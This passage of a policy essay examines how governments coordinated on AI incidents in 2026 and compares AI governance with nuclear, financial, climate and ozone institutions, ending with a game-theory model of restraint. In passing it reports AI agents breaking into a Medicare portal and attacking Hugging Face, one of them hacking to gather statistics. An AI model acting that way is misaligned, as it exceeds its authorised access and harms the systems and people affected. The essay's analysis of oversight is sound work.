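The incidents probably added urgency to US-China talks on AI. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade and AI. The United States proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. The next day Bessent said the two sides should agree on the leading dangers, such as "uncontrollable agents" (*US,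 China to meet again on AI safety in two months*).

Trump and Xi then approved a regular dialogue and an incident channel during Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares it with the Chinese text, which is nearly identical but uses "AI" where the American text uses "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

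Neither side explained how the channel would work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no starting date, and that it remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would share.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to tell each other about, and would probably need technical staff to do this. The Medicare case supports his first point. For the two months before OpenAI recorded the access, the US government could not have learned of it from the company, and so would have had nothing from OpenAI to pass on over a hotline.

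The threshold is hard to set. Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks the governments would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A low threshold could overwhelm officials with reports of minor intrusions, while a high one would exclude the small incidents from which they might learn that agents had started to misbehave.

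### The White House accord with the companies

Bessent said on 21 September that OpenAI's management was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, "not a bunch of agents". Eight days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

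The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". An external auditor could be valuable, particularly one who checks whether a company's agents stay inside their test environments. But none of the three measures requires a company to warn a foreign government after its agent has broken into that government's systems. All six companies had already joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, so the accord did not extend voluntary commitments to any new developer.

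Australia had more reason than most governments to want a say in such an agreement. The accord was between the US government and American companies, so foreign governments depend on Washington to make sure the companies comply with it.

### The foreign ministers in Atlanta

The G20's foreign ministers ended two days of talks in Atlanta on 31 October without a joint text. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, instead issued a chair's statement, which commits only the host. Diplomats told the Associated Press that they had long planned to do without a joint text because of disputes over the wars in Ukraine and Iran, American tariffs and the South China Sea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *G-20 foreign ministers end Atlanta meeting without consensus on key issues* (2026). The lack of a joint text should therefore not be counted as a failure to coordinate on AI.

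AI seems to have been a minor subject at the G20 foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta. *G20 foreign ministers conclude Atlanta meeting with focus on energy security* (News, 2026) lists energy, supply chains, food and the response to Ebola among the topics of Rubio's statement, and doesn't mention AI incidents.

Rubio also met his Australian, Indian and Japanese counterparts there, five weeks after Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach. Their joint statement referred six times to the importance of "Super Intelligence" for economic growth, each time with an asterisk. The footnote explained that in Australia, India and Japan the term means artificial intelligence. The governments could cooperate without agreeing on a name, but the footnote suggests how much diplomatic effort can go into wording.

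### Shenzhen, and the plans for Miami

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be new, because China's testers are outside the institutes' network. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

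NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but its scope depends on what counts as "major" and "involved", and the description comes from Bessent's television interview.

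On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails. His tone may have changed partly because of the incidents, or because of a run of domestic technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

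The dialogue the leaders had approved in September was due to continue in November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed a round for 27 November. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but it is unconfirmed whether officials held this separate round. In mid-November the incident channel was still not working, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

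The G20 leaders are due to consider the Carolina Principles on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort in Doral, where Trump and Xi may also hold their fourth meeting of the year. Setting a starting date for the channel, or naming the office that will answer it, would be more useful than another statement that both countries take the risks seriously.

### Whether anyone had a procedure for warnings

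Australia's first warning came from OpenAI. None of the AI summit series, the institutes' network or the UN bodies appears to have had an agreed procedure for governments to warn each other about an AI incident.

The closest any summit text comes to such a procedure is the Seoul leaders' suggestion that safety institutes might monitor harms and incidents together. The network's published work has been about how to test models. If its members also have a private arrangement for alerts, the Australian institute received no alert through it before the minister's office contacted the institute.

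The UN Scientific Panel had a brief on loss of control ready by 21 September, but its job is to assess evidence after the fact. When the Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, governments did not know that the agent had already been inside the Medicare portal. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

Cybersecurity agencies did more of the practical work. Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, on 15 September. The next day, the directorate contacted OpenAI and helped arrange a call with the company's security team in San Francisco. The directorate has a long-standing partnership with the American, British, Canadian and New Zealand intelligence services, and could have warned them without the public ever finding out.

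Such agencies are also standing expert bodies, though they weren't created for AI. They are good at fixing security holes in websites. They may be less suited to finding out why an agent that was supposed to collect statistics resorted to hacking to get them, which is closer to what an AI safety institute does. On 15 September Services Australia notified one of these agencies but not the AI safety institute.

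### Whether a summit would have helped

The G20 ministers' meeting is some evidence that an AI summit in the autumn of 2026 would not have helped governments much. It brought together ministers from most of the important countries, along with Altman and other company heads, one week after the reports on Hugging Face. Virkkunen raised the attacks, but the ministers still endorsed principles that included nothing on warning each other. A well-timed meeting won't help much if the host wants to discuss something else, and officials had probably settled most of the text beforehand, as they do for AI summits.

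Meetings of leaders did achieve something, though. Trump and Xi approved the incident channel in September, two years after lower-ranking officials had failed to get one started in Switzerland. The two safety institutes or a UN panel probably could not have agreed on such a channel without leaders' permission. Two months later, the channel still lacked a threshold, a list of what to share, and people to answer the alerts, all of which require officials with time and technical knowledge.

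This account rests on half a year and two well-documented incidents, and nobody can test how September would have gone with a summit. A single case can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that governments can only agree on AI at AI summits or that the arrangements of 2026 reliably produced quick warnings, but it can't show how often such arrangements fail. The known incidents are also the ones that companies found and disclosed, so governments may have handled others better or missed them completely.

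The incidents were also mild. Nobody is known to have died, and officials who took nine days over a breach they rated as low in impact might act much faster if a hospital lost power. They would still need someone to tell them, and in June nobody at OpenAI had noticed a problem.

### Whether earlier summits supplied the contacts

Defenders of the summits can reasonably reply that, even if no summit took place, the officials who dealt with the incidents may have known whom to call because they had met at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris or New Delhi. The G20 meeting in Chapel Hill shows how officials can make such contacts. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that American officials there had met their Chinese counterparts and talked about how they could work together.

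The public record suggests that the US-China channel grew out of trade talks rather than the AI summits. Bessent and He already knew each other from trade negotiations, and UDN reports that officials prepared the next round of the AI dialogue within the two countries' existing arrangements for trade talks. The Woodside meeting took place about two weeks after the first summit, at Bletchley Park, where both countries had endorsed the same warning about frontier AI. That summit may have made the subject easier to raise, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did, since the two governments would have been preparing for Woodside anyway.

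The summits may have contributed more indirectly. The Bletchley Park summit helped Britain's institute get access to companies' models, and in April 2026 the institute published alarming results on Mythos, the model that revived American interest in a channel. But Anthropic had already said the model was dangerous, and US officials had their own testers.

Records could settle much of the question of whether summit contacts helped. Emails and call logs would show who contacted whom first, and attendance lists would show whether they had met at a summit. Researchers could also ask officials how they had found the right person. An incident that affected several countries at once would be a stronger test. If governments that had sent the same officials to several summits reached the developer and each other faster than similar governments that had not, the contacts probably helped. Researchers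 would have to compare countries with cyber agencies of similar size, because a large agency would also speed up the response.

Australia has published the kind of record such a study would need. Its government took part in the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, and OpenAI signed the commitments in Seoul. When OpenAI later had to report that its agent had broken into a government website, it used the public inbox.

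## What summits and expert bodies did for nuclear security, finance, climate and ozone

The AI incidents of 2026 give only half a year of evidence about how governments coordinate. Political meetings and standing expert bodies have worked alongside each other for much longer in nuclear security, finance, climate and ozone, and some of the results are measurable.

| Field | Standing body | Political meetings | What governments can count |
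|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security | International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–2016 | Kilograms of material that could go into a bomb |
| Finance | Financial Stability Board, 2009 | G20 leaders' meetings, since 2008 | Banks' capital, and which countries have adopted a rule |
| Climate | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 1988 | UN climate conferences, since 1995 | Tonnes of greenhouse gas |
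| Ozone | Assessment panels of the Montreal Protocol, 1989 | Meetings of the treaty's members, since 1989 | Tonnes of each harmful chemical |

### Four summits on nuclear security

Barack Obama called the first Nuclear Security Summit in 2010 to make it harder for terrorists to get the highly enriched uranium or plutonium they would need for a nuclear bomb. Leaders met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. In total, 53 countries took part.

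The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna was already more than 50 years old. Its inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. They have no such authority over nuclear security, meaning the guards, locks and record-keeping that prevent theft. The agency publishes voluntary guidance on security and sends review teams to governments that invite them.

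The summits' organisers expected each leader to arrive with a specific promise, known as a "house gift". According to the Nuclear Security Summit website, 32 countries made more than 70 of these in 2010. At the Seoul summit, groups of countries also began offering "gift baskets", joint promises on one subject such as smuggling or theft by insiders. Governments could choose whether to join a gift basket, so those that did could go further than the communiqué, which everyone had to accept.

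Counts of the promises vary widely. Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, found more than 935 over the four summits, an average of 18 per country. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) counts over 260 at the first three and nearly 90 at the last, or about 350. It also reports that governments had carried out more than three-quarters of the first 260, but the White House was assessing its own president's project. The amount of uranium is a better measure because there is so little agreement on what counts as one promise.

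According to the White House, governments removed or diluted enough dangerous material for over 150 nuclear weapons, held at more than 50 facilities in 30 countries. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up enough highly enriched uranium for four bombs, and the last of it left the country in 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea. A summit could also help finish a job that had dragged on, as in Argentina. The United States had worked with Argentina for years and had removed over 40 kilograms of the uranium. About 4 kilograms remained that could not go back to the United States, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet on Joint Statement on High-Density Fuel Development*, so the two governments diluted it in time for the 2016 summit.

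The amount was tiny compared with the world's stocks. Material for 150 weapons weighs roughly two to four tonnes, depending on the bomb's design, and the White House put the global total at about 2,000 tonnes. Most of the rest was beyond the summits' reach. According to the *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that campaigns on nuclear risks, 83% of the world's weapons-usable material is military and outside international mechanisms. But weight understates what the summits achieved, because a few kilograms at a university reactor with one night guard may be a bigger risk than a tonne inside a military base.

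The summits also helped bring a treaty amendment into force. A 1979 convention protected nuclear material only while it was moving between countries. In 2005, governments agreed on an amendment extending that protection to nuclear facilities and to material in use or storage, but they were slow to ratify it. Ratifications rose fivefold between 2009 and 2016, and the amendment took effect five weeks after the last summit.

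It is harder to say how much of this would have happened anyway. American programmes to remove uranium from other countries long predated the summits. A 2016 article, republished by TRANSCEND Media Service as *Nuclear Security*, reports that 30 of the 57 countries that had ever held weapons-usable material had got rid of it, nearly always with American help, and many had done so before 2010. Estimates of how many did so during the summit years range from at least eight, in Kutchesfahani and colleagues' count of participants, to 15, in Neakrase's *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (2026). The American programmes supplied the money and the engineers, and the summits most likely added a deadline and a president's attention.

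### After the nuclear summits ended

Progress had begun to slow before the leaders stopped meeting. NTI (2016) reported that seven countries had eliminated their material in the two years before its 2014 index, but only Uzbekistan in the two years after. Physics Today's *Safeguarding nuclear material may be losing urgency* gives 59 improvements across all the index's security measures in 2014 and 43 since then. Part of the reason is that the governments that found it easiest to give up their material had already done so.

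Russia, which has the world's largest stock of weapons-usable material, stayed away from the 2016 summit. It argued that the work belonged in the IAEA, where it had a seat on the same terms as other members. The leaders who attended were preparing to hand the work over, and they approved five action plans, for the IAEA, the UN, the police organisation Interpol and two partnerships against nuclear terrorism. They also set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group of senior officials, to meet every year alongside the IAEA's General Conference. According to the official text, published by GovInfo (2016), the group's task included "promoting and assessing" governments' fulfilment of their summit promises.

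This was a more careful hand-over than any AI summit has attempted, and it still worked only in part. Laura Holgate, the American sherpa, wrote two years later in Kutchesfahani and colleagues' report that officials "often seem to have forgotten" their leaders' pledges. She listed several causes, including quarrels over the IAEA's budget, resentment among countries that had not been invited, and Russian efforts to undermine anything that looked like a legacy of the summits. The IAEA's ministerial meeting in December 2016 produced a weak result. The agency has about 170 members, but Holgate says the arguments came mostly from the countries that had been most active at the summits. They had known each other's positions for years, but without their presidents in the room they had less reason to compromise.

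Neakrase reports that the Contact Group struggled to keep senior officials attending and went dormant during the pandemic. In 2024, ministers at an IAEA conference on nuclear security failed for the first time to agree on a declaration. Only two countries have eliminated their weapons-usable material since 2016.

NTI's index scores countries' nuclear security out of 100, and only some of its editions since 2016 fit the idea that the end of the summits caused the decline. NTI (2018) found that progress had accelerated since the last summit, perhaps because governments were still carrying out what they had promised there. Holgate (2020), in *The 2020 NTI Nuclear Security Index*, linked the slowdown that appeared two years later to the loss of the summits' "driving force", though she had helped run them and may be inclined to think well of them. In 2023 the median score of countries with nuclear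 material fell for the first time, by 2.5 points, and NTI named eight countries that had increased their stocks.

The latest edition, which NTI (2026) published in September, records the largest drop for any country since the index began. The United States fell from 76 to 66, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, mainly because the second Trump administration had made the American nuclear regulator less independent. Russia had produced about 4,000 kilograms of new nuclear material since 2023, enough for more than 300 weapons, or about twice as many as could be made from the material removed through the summits. A fifth summit might have done little about either country's actions, since both governments were acting deliberately.

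Technical work held up better than political work. Summit pledges had brought the IAEA's nuclear security office more money and higher status, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). Governments kept requesting its reviews and workshops. In March 2024, people from more than 50 countries attended a symposium on insider threats that had begun as a "gift basket", a joint pledge by a group of countries at the summits.

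The amended convention also required its members to hold a conference five years after it took effect, so this political meeting did not depend on leaders' interest. They held it in 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and still agreed on an outcome document by consensus. A majority then asked for another, which is due in 2027. Members have been less reliable about the convention's other duties. They must tell the IAEA which laws they have passed to carry out the convention, but only a small portion did so under the original version.

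### The board that the G20 leaders created

In finance, the G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) at their second meeting, in April 2009, by expanding a smaller forum of financial officials. The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. It has a small permanent staff in Basel, and its decisions are not binding.

The leaders gave the board its mandate, and the board's staff and members did the detailed work. In 2009 the leaders asked for ways to let a giant bank fail without wrecking the economy or making taxpayers pay, and in 2011 they endorsed the board's answer. Each year since 2011, the board and the Basel Committee, an older group of bank supervisors, have named the 29 or 30 banks whose failure would do the most damage. Those banks must be able to absorb larger losses than others. The board published a similar list of insurers in 2013 but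 dropped it when the insurance supervisors developed a better method, a technical correction that would have been hard to make at an annual meeting of presidents.

The board checks whether its members do what they agreed, partly through peer reviews. In a country review, officials from other members examine one country's financial rules. In a thematic review, they examine how all the members have handled one subject. These reviews don't always assess whether the measures work. An FSB review of money market funds listed the measures that members had adopted or planned, but left their effectiveness to a later study.

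Crypto-assets are a useful test because the G20 leaders specifically backed the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) recommendations on them in New Delhi in 2023. Two years later, a thematic review found "significant gaps and inconsistencies" in how members had carried them out, according to the FSB's *Implementation Monitoring*. Many governments were late even though the leaders had a competent body, a finished text and a follow-up date. However, someone was responsible for checking governments' progress and reporting the delays.

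The Financial Stability Board's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), an interim report, is the fullest account of the board's record. Members had most fully adopted the reforms agreed soon after the 2008 financial crisis, and had adopted later ones much less evenly. Reforms to derivatives trading were largely complete. The review suggests that governments acted more readily while the crisis was recent, and that the pandemic may also have distracted them later. It calls the recent trend of delayed or stalled reforms "concerning".

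Countries have been slow to adopt Basel III, the main set of rules on how much capital and cash banks must hold. Most Basel Committee members adopted the 2010 rules, though often well after the deadline. The final rules, agreed in 2017, were due to take effect in January 2023. In autumn 2025 the United States and Britain, home to two of the world's largest financial centres, had still not put the last of them into force. Britain planned to do so in 2027. American regulators had proposed a version in 2023 that met strong opposition, and had set no new date. Full adoption will probably have taken nearly 20 years from the first Basel III proposals.

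Between 2009 and 2024, G20 communiqués mentioned Basel III 27 times, usually to urge governments to adopt it fully and on time. These yearly requests evidently gave leaders little power over their own regulators and legislatures, or perhaps some leaders were not sincere. Still, the rules already in force helped shield banks in 2023, when several American lenders and Credit Suisse collapsed.

The review deserves some caution, because the board was assessing itself. It appointed an outside chair, Randal Quarles, but the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* describes him as a former head of the board. Still, he had little to gain from the criticism, which reflects badly on some of the board's most powerful members.

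A standing body can also warn leaders when they are likely to miss their own targets. The G20 wanted international payments to be faster, cheaper and more transparent by 2027. CIJ Europe's *G20 Cross-Border Payments Roadmap* (2025) reports that the Financial Stability Board found most of the policy work finished, but costs had barely changed and governments were unlikely to meet the targets in full.

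The board has permanent staff, but they do not protect it from a change of mind among the member governments it depends on for direction. Its priorities for 2026, when the United States would chair the G20, included "modernising regulations". Jones (2025), in *G20 financial watchdog backs modernising regulations*, notes that the Trump administration was keen to ease rules. Some old rules do need updating, though, and the board's head promised to keep watching for risks.

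### Agreed climate science and rising emissions

Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, before there was any climate treaty. Its first report came out in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate convention two years later at a summit in Rio de Janeiro. They have held climate conferences almost every year since 1995.

The IPCC's scientists are volunteers who assess published research. Unlike most scientific reports, theirs have a summary that governments must approve. The scientists first write long chapters, which experts and governments review. Delegates from the panel's member governments, now 195, then go through the short summary for policymakers line by line. They can ask for a sentence to be clarified, shortened or deleted, and all of them must accept the result. The scientists attend and can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters.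 In 2021, approving the summary on the physical science alone took two weeks.

The procedure lets governments protect themselves. In 2014 they cut figures showing emissions by countries' income level from a summary, because the grouping might have affected how the coming negotiations divided obligations among countries. The figures stayed in the underlying chapters, which few ministers read.

Yet governments also approved steadily stronger statements on the main question of whether people were changing the climate. In 1995 the IPCC found a "discernible" human influence. In 2007 it said people had very likely caused most of the recent warming, and in 2021 it called human influence "unequivocal". Oil exporters accepted that wording too. After that, a government that refused to cut its emissions could hardly give doubts about the science as its reason.

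Many governments refused to cut emissions, or cut too little. The IPCC estimated that the world's greenhouse gas emissions were 54% higher in 2019 than in 1990, the year of its first report. Emissions might have grown faster without the panel, so the rise doesn't show that it failed. The UN Environment Programme's projections of warming this century have fallen from between 3 and 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 to about 2.8°C under current policies. Cheap solar panels explain some of that improvement, and the policies that made them cheap were partly a response to the science.

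Leaders' meetings have had mixed results too. More than 100 leaders went to the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen, which only took note of an accord that a smaller group had drafted. About 150 attended the opening day in Paris six years later, and governments reached an agreement there. They had spent the intervening years preparing it, and they let each country choose its own target, much as countries had chosen their own commitments, called "house gifts", at the nuclear summits.

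The IPCC kept working after American interest fell. It published three special reports in the two years after Donald Trump announced, in 2017, that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Governments had requested one of them, on warming of 1.5°C, at the Paris conference. The IPCC finished it on time, but at the climate conference in December 2018, four of those governments (the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait) stopped the others from "welcoming" it.

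### The ozone treaty's link between findings and rules

The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In the 1970s chemists worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in fridges and spray cans, could destroy it. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Ministers and officials did nearly all the negotiating, without a series of leaders' summits.

The original treaty was fairly weak. Rich countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. But it also required members to reassess the controls at least every four years, using the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and to convene panels of experts before each reassessment. There are now three panels, one on the state of the atmosphere, one on the effects on health and nature, and one on technology and costs.

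The treaty also made it easy to act on what the panels found. Members can tighten the limits on a chemical already listed by making an "adjustment", which binds every member about six months after notification without new ratification. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most rich members and most developing ones. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify.

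The members soon used this power. The first panel reports, in 1989, showed that a 50% cut would not be enough. In London in 1990 the members agreed to end rich countries' use of CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Developing countries got more time and a fund to help them pay. The treaty has since ended about 99% of the use of the chemicals it controls. In 2022 the scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

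In 2018, when few politicians were still thinking about CFCs, scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although production was supposed to have ended in 2010. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped researchers trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Researchers found the problem because they had kept measuring the air, regardless of when summits were held.

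The panels deserve only part of the credit for this. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest could profit from the replacements. Velasco and colleagues attribute the treaty's success partly to its clearly defined scope. Climate scientists had a panel at least as large and thorough, but they were asking governments to change how people heat homes, travel and make steel. The comparison suggests that good assessments help most when there is an affordable next step and a rule specifying who must take it.

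### How far the comparison holds for AI

These cases are a poor sample because they were chosen for their fame, and people who want new institutions for AI tend to know how each one turned out. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention appears less often in such comparisons, although it deals with one of the dangers that most worry AI researchers. It has no inspectors, and talks on adding an inspection system collapsed in 2001. With only four cases, which also differ in cost, technology and the number of countries that matter, nobody can separate the effect of an institution from everything else. Whether the expert body or the treaty came first also explains little. The ozone panels followed a treaty and the IPCC preceded one, but the cost of replacing coal and oil probably mattered far more.

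AI's speed of change is a more serious difference. Stored uranium changes little in four years, so a review every four or five years is reasonable. At the pace that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber task a model can complete would double about ten times in four years, a roughly thousandfold increase. That pace may well not continue, but either way a body on the ozone panels' timetable would learn of changes too late. Taking twenty years over a set of rules, as with Basel III, would be far too slow.

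Private companies also hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI, a situation with parallels in finance and ozone protection. Banks know more about their loans than central bankers do, and engineers from the companies that made and used CFCs sat on the ozone treaty's technical committees, where they could say which replacements worked. The important difference from finance is that a bank supervisor has the legal power to see a bank's records, while Britain's institute can test models only with the developers' permission.

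The hardest difference to get around is that AI has no agreed quantity to count. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes copying some of the nuclear institutions and counting advanced chips. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of them, in buildings that are hard to hide, and few companies make the chips. The sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have between six and 59 manufacturers each, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three, so by this measure AI would be easier to monitor than uranium.

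Belfield acknowledges that his argument assumes progress will continue to depend on ever more computing power. If developers find ways to train equally dangerous models with far fewer chips, or to spread the training over many small sites, counting chips will not detect them. Chip counts also indicate what somebody could build, but governments need to know what a finished model can do. A finished model can also be copied. Once the uranium left Ukraine, the country no longer had it, but nobody can remove a published model from every computer that has downloaded it. Downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. A campaign to clean up dangerous models one country at a time, modelled on the nuclear summits, would therefore achieve very little.

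Governments can track what has been done about a danger even when they cannot measure the danger itself. Much of the Financial Stability Board's monitoring consists of recording which members have a rule in force, although having a rule doesn't make a bank safe. For AI, someone could record how many frontier models outsiders tested before release, or how many days a developer took to tell a government about a break-in by its agent. Australia waited 83 days in the Medicare case. A target of three days would be easy to check and would still be meaningful when the next model came out.

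House gifts also seem likely to work for AI, despite its differences from nuclear security. They require only that a named government promise something specific before a meeting where it will have to report on it, whatever the speed of the technology and even without a perfect measure of risk. The AI companies' safety frameworks suggest that this method works outside the nuclear field, but also that people will deliver the easiest version of what they promised.

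Another lesson that should carry over to AI is to put the date of the next review, and who pays for it, in writing while leaders are still alarmed. Governments did most in finance in the years just after they had been frightened, and interest in nuclear security faded even though the danger remained. Fading interest is a bigger problem for AI because it changes faster, so new risks will keep appearing after ministers have moved on. The ozone treaty and the nuclear convention included both terms, and their members went on meeting. The nuclear Contact Group stopped meeting because it had instructions to meet every year but no treaty behind it.

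The link between expert findings and rules is harder to transfer to AI. Members of the ozone treaty could tighten a limit quickly because they had already agreed on the limit. Governments have not agreed on risk thresholds for AI, so if an expert panel found a model to be dangerous, there would be no agreed limit to tighten. Governments could start with a much smaller rule, such as requiring a developer to inform certain governments when a model produces certain test results. Even that would need the consent of the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. In both nuclear security and finance, international bodies could do little when their largest members lost interest.

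## Can summits stand in for standing expert bodies?

Whether the United States and China would accept a common limit on frontier AI depends partly on what each expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when a promise made at a summit could change either country's decision and when only inspection could change it.

### A game between two countries

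Suppose two countries each choose whether to let their AI developers race or to restrain them by holding back models that nobody can yet show to be safe. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to each country. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

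Both countries do best if both show restraint. The worst outcome for either country is to show restraint alone, because it falls behind and the other still builds the dangerous models.

Let *p* be the probability that A's leaders assign to B restraining. Restraint is then worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* + 2. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* is at least *p* + 2, so *p* must be at least 2/3.

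A summit could make a difference here just by changing the opinion A's leaders have of B. If they think there is a 60% chance that B will hold back, racing is worth 2.6 and restraint 2.4, so they race. If a declaration persuades them that the chance is 70%, racing is worth 2.7 and restraint 2.8, so they hold back. Economists call this an assurance game.

A still needs a reason to believe the declaration. B would promise restraint even if it secretly planned to race, because racing gets it 3 if A restrains and only 2 if A races. A promise is more convincing if B would lose a lot by breaking it, or if A can check whether B kept its earlier ones.

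Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 5 rather than 3, perhaps because leaders expect the first country with a much stronger model to gain a lasting military lead. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2, and restraint would be worthwhile only if *p* were at least 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even if A is certain that B will restrain, it gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and even a sincere declaration cannot solve it.

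A penalty might make restraint worthwhile. Suppose a country that races while the other restrains is caught with probability *d* and then loses *F*. Racing alone is now worth 5 − *dF* on average, so if the other country is sure to restrain, restraint is at least as good as racing only when *d* times *F* is at least 1. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty must be at least 2; if they catch a tenth, it must be at least 10; and if they can't detect any, no penalty is large enough.

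If *dF* rises to 2, racing alone is worth 3 again and the countries return to the assurance game, where a belief of two-thirds is enough. Good inspectors would therefore make summits more useful, because one leader's promises could again affect another's decisions.

B can penalize a breach itself, without a court or an agency. If the two countries face the same choice again next year, B can respond to a breach it has discovered by racing in that round, which leaves A with 2 instead of 4. A country that cares as much about next year as about this year would then restrain itself if it expected to be caught at least half the time. This is probably the best theoretical argument for doing without an agency that can punish. Someone must still be able to detect a breach, and the argument fails if one year's lead is enough to make the other country's response irrelevant.

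Inspectors may also wrongly accuse an honest country. If they do so with probability *f*, the condition becomes (*d* − *f*)*F* of at least 1. With a penalty *F* of 2 and an *f* of 10%, they would have to catch 60% of real breaches instead of 50%. In the safety institutes' joint tests, human markers disagreed about what counted as a failure, so false accusations would be a practical problem.

The payoffs depend on what leaders believe about AI as well as about each other. Racing alone is worth 5 only to a leader who thinks the winner will stay in control of what it builds. A scientific report that convinced leaders otherwise could lower that figure to 3 or less without any inspections. The US Treasury secretary has named uncontrollable agents as a leading danger, and they would also threaten the country that won the race.

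The game treats each country as a single decision-maker, although companies do most of the racing and a government may not know what its own developers are doing. It also assumes that both sides agree on what restraint means. Without agreed risk thresholds, A and B could honestly disagree about whether A had held back.

### How much changes between summits

The New Delhi and Geneva summits are sixteen months apart. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic estimated that the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long it would take a person, was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double four times between the two summits. If the best model could complete a one-hour task when leaders met in New Delhi, its successor could complete a 16-hour task by the time they meet in Geneva.

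This estimate is uncertain. Anthropic sells AI models and benefits if people expect them to improve quickly. METR, which measures task length across many models, considers its figures above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Britain's AI Security Institute changed its own estimate for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7 months within a few months. The table shows how much depends on the rate.

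| Interval | Example | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | The British institute's first two reports on Mythos Preview | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | The original plan for AI summits | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | The UN Scientific Panel's annual reports | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 16 months | New Delhi to Geneva | 16 times | 4 times |

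A model that can complete tasks 16 times as long isn't necessarily 16 times as dangerous. But even fourfold growth would make a model's test results badly out of date by the next summit. Leaders could not fix this by meeting every month, because they don't have time and would not run the tests themselves.

The calculation matters much less for promises that don't depend on what the newest model can do, such as a deadline for reporting break-ins. Summits can agree on such rules if someone applies them between meetings. Permanent bodies can also be slow to set up, as the UN's scientific panel was.

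### Keeping the summits informal

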